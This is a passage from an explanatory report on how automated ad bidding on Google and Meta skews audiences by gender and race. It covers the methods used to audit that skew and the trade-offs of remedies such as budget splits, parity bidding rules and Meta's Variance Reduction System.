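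The maximum-bid test suggested earlier works best if the higher bid wins nearly every auction. Suppose the male share is 0.55 at the usual bid and 0.52 when the ad appears on almost every matching search. The auctions then account for about three percentage points of the skew. The remaining two points above an even split come from who searches and which searches Google matches, or from errors in the gender labels.

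Even this would not fully separate the effect of rivals' prices from the effect of predicted responses, because a high enough bid overcomes both. The advertiser would need Google's records of lost auctions to separate them fully.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers without an advertiser to work with can buy ads themselves. Imana and colleagues spent several months and nearly $5,000 on their 2021 audit. They suggest that platforms could give auditors a discount, but acknowledge that ordinary advertisers might pose as auditors to get it. Researchers who buy search ads also learn only about those ads, not about other advertisers' campaigns.

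Public ad libraries cover many more advertisers but contain less detail. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, including Google Search, to publish the ads they show, who paid for them, the main targeting criteria and how many people the ads reached. It does not require a gender breakdown of that number. Meta's library provides one for ads shown in the EU, but Google's does not appear to. For search ads, a library can therefore show that an advertiser excluded women, but not that a campaign with gender-neutral targeting reached few of them.

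Volunteers can supply some of the missing information by installing software that records the ads they see, a method known as data donation. They can state their own gender, so researchers don't have to rely on Google's labels, and they have real browsing histories, which simulated users lack. Because the software can also record searches where the ad did not appear, a researcher could compare how often men and women see the ad after typing the same query.

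The difficulty is recruiting enough volunteers. Suppose an ad appears on 30 per cent of men's searches and 25 per cent of women's. Detecting that gap by the same standards as above would take about 2,400 relevant searches by each gender. If only one volunteer in a hundred looked up business grants during the study, the researcher would need 240,000 men and 240,000 women. Asking volunteers to type a particular query would cut this to 2,400 of each. Real people would still be making the searches, although the queries would be artificial.

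A platform can also give an auditor data directly, though this may leave the auditor dependent on the platform. Under Meta's housing settlement, an outside firm, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets its targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, according to a 2025 evaluation by Imana and colleagues. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse totals for each housing ad, and the firm recalculates the gap between the ad's audience and the baseline. Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. It can catch errors in Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking the totals.

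The EU's Digital Services Act may offer a stronger way to find the cause. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request unpublished data from very large platforms and search engines, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to the right to non-discrimination, so a study of a campaign confined to one American state would probably not qualify. A researcher could in principle ask Google for the number of matching searches, auctions entered and auctions won, by gender, which would show where a skew arose. Google could ask the regulator to amend the request if it would expose trade secrets.

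The state agency's vendor owned the campaign data and kept no documentation, so the agency had to ask for its own figures through one-off support requests. Corpus and Koenecke report that this blocked evaluations of skew, and that the agency has since drawn up a standard format for the data it will request from future vendors. A contract could also require the vendor to keep a dated record of every change to bids, budgets, keywords and ad text. Without that record, an advertiser who notices a sudden change in the male share may be unable to tell whether somebody changed the campaign that week.

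## What reduces skew and what it costs

The most direct remedy is a budget split, in which the advertiser replaces a single campaign with several, each aimed at one gender group and given its own budget. The bidding software can still select which women see the ad, but it cannot spend the women's budget on men.

The simplest version has one campaign for men and one for women, which leaves out everyone whose gender Google doesn't know. Corpus and Koenecke wanted to include those people because a government agency should be able to reach anybody in its state. They report that Google lets advertisers target unknown users only together with men or with women. For six weeks in January and February 2025, they replaced each of the state agency's two campaigns with four new ones, which ran in alternating pairs.

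| | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle A | Women | Men and unknown users |
| Cycle B | Men | Women and unknown users |

Each cycle covered all users. The two campaigns that included users of unknown gender ran at different times, because otherwise they would have competed for the same people. Corpus and Koenecke varied the days and hours of each cycle and split the budget equally between the men's and women's campaigns.

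### What the split changed

The table below combines the two single-gender campaigns in one column and the two campaigns with unknown users in another. All shares exclude unknown users.

| | Original campaign | One gender plus unknown | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise clicks** | | | |
| Male share of spend | 0.563 | 0.532 | 0.499 |
| Male share of impressions | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
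| 99 per cent interval for impressions | 0.548 to 0.554 | 0.533 to 0.561 | 0.510 to 0.534 |
| **Maximise conversions** | | | |
| Male share of impressions | 0.486 | 0.494 | 0.526 |
| 99 per cent interval for impressions | 0.480 to 0.491 | 0.478 to 0.511 | 0.508 to 0.543 |

Spend in the single-gender campaigns was even almost automatically, because Corpus and Koenecke set equal budgets and Google spent them. In the campaigns with unknown users, the interval for the male share of spend runs from 0.495 to 0.568. Corpus and Koenecke count this as parity because the interval includes 0.5. But it also includes the original share, 0.563, so the share may not have changed.

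Their claim that the version with unknown users reduced the skew in impressions is also weak. Under maximise clicks, the evidence is a fall from 0.550 to 0.547. Allowing for chance in both figures, the true change could be between a fall of about 0.018 and a rise of about 0.010. The change under maximise conversions, from 0.486 to 0.494, is also within the margin of error.

The changes in the single-gender campaigns are too large to be chance. Under maximise clicks, the male share fell by 2.8 percentage points. Corpus and Koenecke calculate that a change of this size in the original campaign would have meant more than 4,000 extra impressions for women, compared with about 400 for the version with unknown users. Under maximise conversions, the male share rose by 4.0 percentage points, from 1.4 points below parity in the original campaign to 2.6 points above it in the single-gender campaigns.

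The split may not have caused even these changes. The original campaigns ended in November 2024, so different people may have been searching by January, and the new campaigns had no record for the software to learn from. Corpus and Koenecke also lacked the money to test the two-way split alone. Their men-only and women-only campaigns never ran at the same time, so the "one gender only" column is an approximation. Adding a third cycle with the original campaign, and a fourth with the two single-gender campaigns together, would have allowed a fair comparison within the same weeks.

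The two versions of the split ran during the same six weeks, so comparing them with each other is safer. Leaving out unknown users lowered the male share by 0.025 under maximise clicks and raised it by 0.032 under maximise conversions. Both differences exceed the margin of error.

This comparison also suggests what caused the original skew. The male shares under the two goals were 0.064 apart in the original campaigns but only 0.004 apart in the single-gender campaigns. We would expect the gap to shrink if the software had been moving money between men and women according to the goal, because separate budgets prevent that. The single-gender campaigns still leaned slightly towards men under both goals, perhaps because more men were searching or because rivals paid more to reach women. In the campaigns with unknown users, the gap between the goals was still 0.053, possibly because the software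 could move money between labelled and unlabelled users.

An advertiser who copied the whole design would run all four campaigns, so its overall male share would be between those of the two versions. If the published intervals come from the usual formula, the agency's overall male share was about 0.53 under maximise clicks and 0.51 under maximise conversions.

### Why equal budgets reached more men

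Nasr and Tschantz warned in 2019 that separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets would achieve parity only if both groups cost the same to reach. In the agency's single-gender campaigns, which used maximise clicks bidding, a thousand impressions cost about 10 per cent more for women, so equal spending bought more impressions for men.

In the original campaign, impressions shown to men cost slightly more than those shown to women. Splitting the campaign may have reversed this, because it raised women's share of the spend on labelled users from 44 to 50 per cent. To spend the extra money, the women's campaign may have had to win auctions that had been too expensive for the original campaign.

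In the earlier example of price competition, men and women each make 10,000 searches and are equally likely to click, but rival prices range up to $0.20 per impression for men and $0.24 for women. The advertiser has $458 to spend.

| | One campaign | Equal budgets | Equal impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's budget | $250 | $229 | $208 |
| Women's budget | $208 | $229 | $250 |
| Impressions to men | 5,000 | 4,787 | 4,564 |
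| Impressions to women | 4,167 | 4,370 | 4,564 |
| Male share | 0.545 | 0.523 | 0.500 |
| CPM for men | $50 | $48 | $46 |
| CPM for women | $50 | $52 | $55 |

Equal budgets remove only about half of the skew. To reach parity, the advertiser has to give 55 per cent of the money to the women's campaign, which reduces the advertiser's total impressions by less than half a per cent.

The higher CPM for women after the agency's split does not prove that rivals were bidding more for women. The male shares would be the same if rivals paid the same for both genders and men made 20 per cent more searches. The women's campaign would then have to bid higher to spend its half of the money on fewer searches.

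Corpus and Koenecke advise advertisers to keep adjusting the budgets as costs change. One way is to set each gender's budget in proportion to its latest CPM. In the example, the first adjustment reduces the male share from 0.523 to 0.511 and the second reduces it to 0.506. It takes several rounds because raising the women's budget also makes women more expensive to reach. The agency's single-gender maximise clicks campaigns had only about 2,000 labelled impressions a week, so weekly adjustments would mostly have followed noise, and monthly ones would be safer.

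### The cost of leaving out unknown users

The agency's costs rose much more than in the example. For both bidding goals, CPM was lowest in the original campaign, higher in the campaigns with unknown users and highest in the single-gender campaigns. Showing ads to women cost more than showing them to men in the single-gender campaigns, and Corpus and Koenecke report a much smaller gap in the campaigns with unknown users. They show these costs only in a chart. For maximise clicks, the shares of spend and impressions imply that the gap shrank from about 10 per cent to 6, but the spend figures are too imprecise to confirm that it shrank.

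Part of the extra cost comes from spending the same money on fewer people. Suppose unknown users make 40 per cent of the searches and the advertiser excludes them. In auctions like those in the example, the same budget would buy 23 per cent fewer impressions, and CPM would be 29 per cent higher. This does not explain why the campaigns that included unknown users also cost more than the original. The time of year and the new campaigns' lack of history are possible reasons.

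Including unknown users gives the advertiser less control over the split between men and women. Suppose two campaigns have equal budgets. If the one for men and unknown users spends $60 of every $100 on men, and the one for women and unknown users spends $53 of every $100 on women, men will account for 53 per cent of the labelled spend, which is the share the agency saw. The advertiser cannot correct this precisely, because the software decides how much of each budget goes to people without a label.

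A separate campaign for unknown users would solve the problem and make the alternating cycles unnecessary. Corpus and Koenecke say Google doesn't allow one, but Google's *Reach people of specific age and gender*, an AdWords-era help page, said advertisers could "target or exclude" people of unknown gender. Google now lists female, male and unknown as separate options for search campaigns, without stating whether an advertiser can select unknown alone. An advertiser planning a split should test this in its own account first. If Google accepts the setting, the advertiser will need three campaigns instead of four.

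Google also lets advertisers bid higher or lower for a gender while still showing the ad to everyone. This would be simpler than a split, but Google does not say in its description of the feature whether automated bidding follows these adjustments.

### Changing the goal or the cost target

Switching the bidding goal requires changing one setting and needs no gender targeting. The agency's original maximise conversions campaign had a male share of 0.486, closer to parity than the 0.522 under maximise clicks with the single-gender split.

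But the switch can greatly reduce reach. On the same daily budget, the original maximise clicks campaign had roughly 81,000 impressions for women, and the maximise conversions campaign had about 28,000. An agency that switched to reach women more fairly could show them its ad about a third as often.

For an advertiser whose male visitors convert more often, the same switch could increase the skew towards men. Corpus and Koenecke say no theory predicts this for a given group, so the advertiser has to test each goal and record the results.

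Raising the cost target or removing a bid limit should reduce the skew if women are more expensive to reach. But in the earlier example with a higher minimum price for women, an advertiser who raised the target from $15 to $21 would pay 40 per cent more for each conversion and still have a male share of 0.574. Corpus and Koenecke include the cost target in their checklist for advertisers but did not vary it. The nearest experiment is by Ali and colleagues on Facebook, where ads with larger daily budgets reached a higher proportion of women.

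### Bidding rules that enforce parity

A budget split controls how much an advertiser spends on reaching each gender. Some researchers have designed bidding rules that directly control the number of impressions or clicks.

Nasr and Tschantz set a limit, K, on the difference between the numbers of auctions won for men and for women. With K set to 1, an advertiser that has won one more auction for men than for women must skip all auctions for men until it wins one for a woman. The limit applies after every auction, so the campaign would pass an audit at any time.

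This changes how much an advertiser should bid. Suppose an impression is worth 20 to the advertiser, whoever sees it. Rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men, and the winner pays the next-highest bid. The advertiser expects one woman followed by two men.

| | Result | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| No parity rule | Loses the woman, wins both men | 30 |
| Parity rule, bids 20 for everyone | Loses the woman, wins one man and must skip the other | 15 |
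| Parity rule, bids 22 for the woman | Wins all three | 29 |

The advertiser pays 21 for the woman and so loses 1 on her, but winning her allows it to win a second man and gain another 15. The general rule is:

best bid = value of this impression + δ × (expected future gain after winning − expected future gain after losing)

Here δ is the chance that the campaign continues to another auction. The formula raises bids for the gender that is behind and lowers them for the gender that is ahead. Nasr and Tschantz also design a looser rule, inspired by the four-fifths guideline in US employment regulation. It compares the proportion of available auctions the advertiser wins for each gender, so it allows for unequal numbers of men and women.

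Nasr and Tschantz tested the rules only in simulations. One used 18 million bids that advertisers placed on Yahoo's search engine in 2002 and 2003. The data did not include the searchers' genders, so the simulation used the same prices for men and women. A second simulation used invented prices that were higher for women. The cost of parity was small when K was large, and Nasr and Tschantz call it manageable in the more realistic settings. It rose when impressions for women were both expensive and scarce, because the advertiser could not buy more impressions for men until it won some for women. The ad platform's revenue fell by only 0.7 per cent in the worst case.

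Livni Navon and colleagues add a quota for each group's share of clicks to the usual budget limit. For a target of half men and half women, their formula gives:

bid for a woman's click = (value of the click + β/2) ÷ α

bid for a man's click = (value of the click − β/2) ÷ α

The constant α keeps the campaign within its budget, and β is just large enough to meet the quota. If a click is worth $2, α is 1, and β is $0.40, the advertiser bids $2.20 for women and $1.80 for men.

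Requiring equal bids, which may look fairer, can make parity very expensive. Livni Navon and colleagues give an example with $5 to spend on two groups of 50 people. In group A, 25 people cost 10 cents each to reach, 20 cost 40 cents and five cost a dollar. In group B, 40 cost 10 cents and ten cost 40 cents. An advertiser free to choose its bids can buy 25 people from each group at 10 cents, which achieves parity and reaches as many people as $5 can. If it must bid the same for everyone, the only bid that gives parity is a dollar, and the money runs out after about 21 people.

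They then simulated job ads using census survey data from California, assuming that women's clicks cost 10 per cent more. Their method achieved proportional representation and was at least as useful to the advertiser as a single bid for everyone. However, it sometimes met the quota with women from outside the job's industry. A quota for clicks or impressions does not guarantee that the extra women will find the ad useful.

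Neither method appears to have been tested live on a search engine. Both require knowing each person's gender before bidding, and neither has a rule for people whose gender is unknown. An advertiser using Google's automated bidding does not set the bid for each search, so Google would have to offer parity as an option. Nasr and Tschantz argue that this would be easier for a platform than redesigning its auction, because only the bids of advertisers who chose the option would change.

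### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to meet the targets for housing ads in its 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department.

Imana and colleagues describe how VRS works. While a housing ad runs, VRS repeatedly compares the ad's audience so far with the mix of people eligible to see it. When the ad enters an auction, a machine-learning model raises or lowers its bid for that viewer. The model uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the gap between the actual and eligible audiences, but it does not receive the viewer's gender or race. Advertisers cannot see the adjustments or what they cost.

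To measure the effect, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads with a budget of $20 each. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned VRS on. The ads were for other things, such as golf, hair products and colleges, because Meta could have rejected a real housing ad without the label.

The results provide little evidence about whether VRS reduces gender skew, because the gap was already below five percentage points without it in 15 of the 18 ad pairs used to measure gender. The effect on race was much clearer. The racial gap was more than ten points for all 18 ads without VRS and less than ten for all 18 with it. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS. This may make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were, but it is unlikely to be the only reason for such a consistent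 difference.

On average, the ads with VRS reached 9.8 per cent fewer people, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 per cent more. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups compared saw less of the ad, so VRS made the audience more even partly by showing the ad to fewer people.

Meta chose to extend VRS to job and credit ads, but it seemed to have much less effect on them. The audience for the hair product ad was 60 to 65 per cent Black without VRS, 43 to 44 per cent with the housing label, and 55 to 60 per cent with a job or credit label.

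Imana and colleagues also compared VRS with a $20 budget split equally between four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, the split reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. This is consistent with the agency's experience that splitting raised costs, because Corpus and Koenecke compared their split with an ordinary campaign rather than VRS. The Facebook ads also went to people from voter records that listed their gender and race, so no one had to be left out because their gender or race was unknown.

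VRS has never covered Google Search, and it is unclear whether Meta still uses it. The Justice Department's web page on the Meta case lists reviews of the system from June 2023 to the end of 2024. When the two sides agreed on the system's targets in January 2023, the department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and Meta does not appear to have announced whether it has kept the system.

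### Where advertisers cannot split by gender

The state agency could split its campaigns by gender because it was advertising business advice and grants, but an employer advertising jobs often cannot. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate ads for men and women about careers in science and engineering, Facebook refused because of the rules on job advertising.

Google's *Restricted targeting in personalised advertising* prohibits ads for housing, employment and consumer finance in the United States and Canada from targeting people by gender, age, parental status, marital status or postcode. Google tells advertisers who break the rule to turn all the gender options back on. Each of the four campaigns in the agency's design excludes at least one gender, so none would be allowed for a job ad in those two countries.

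The ban originally covered housing, employment and credit, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Prevent Housing, Employment & Credit Advertisers From More Targeting*. Google began enforcing it for the wider category of consumer finance on 28 February 2024, according to the same site's *Google Ads Won't Allow Personalized Ads For Consumer Finance In February 2024*.

Google does not impose this ban in other countries, but it requires advertisers to follow local law. An employer in the European Union might therefore be able to run separate campaigns for men and women and still break the law. A campaign that excludes women from a job ad could count as direct discrimination even if a second campaign shows them the same ad.

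The ban usefully stops an employer from running separate campaigns for men and women and giving 90 per cent of the budget to the one for men. But it also stops an employer from using separate campaigns to give women an equal share. Livni Navon and colleagues note that US guidance on job ads is unclear about whether fair treatment means bidding equally for each group or reaching each group in proportion.

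A platform could resolve this by running the split itself and fixing the proportions, so that advertisers could not misuse it. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta do this, since it already estimates the data needed and divides budgets automatically for advertisers. Google could offer something similar for people it has labelled, but it would have to decide how to treat everyone else.

Until then, an employer in the United States or Canada can use only remedies that do not involve gender targeting, such as changing the bidding goal, raising the cost target, adding a broader set of keywords or spending some of the money elsewhere. Corpus and Koenecke recommend that public agencies consider offline outreach. They cite a health insurance programme in Georgia that missed its enrolment target despite spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on Google and Meta advertising. External auditors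 suggested working with libraries and faith groups instead. The Georgia case concerned low enrolment rather than gender skew, so it does not show that offline outreach would reach a more even audience.
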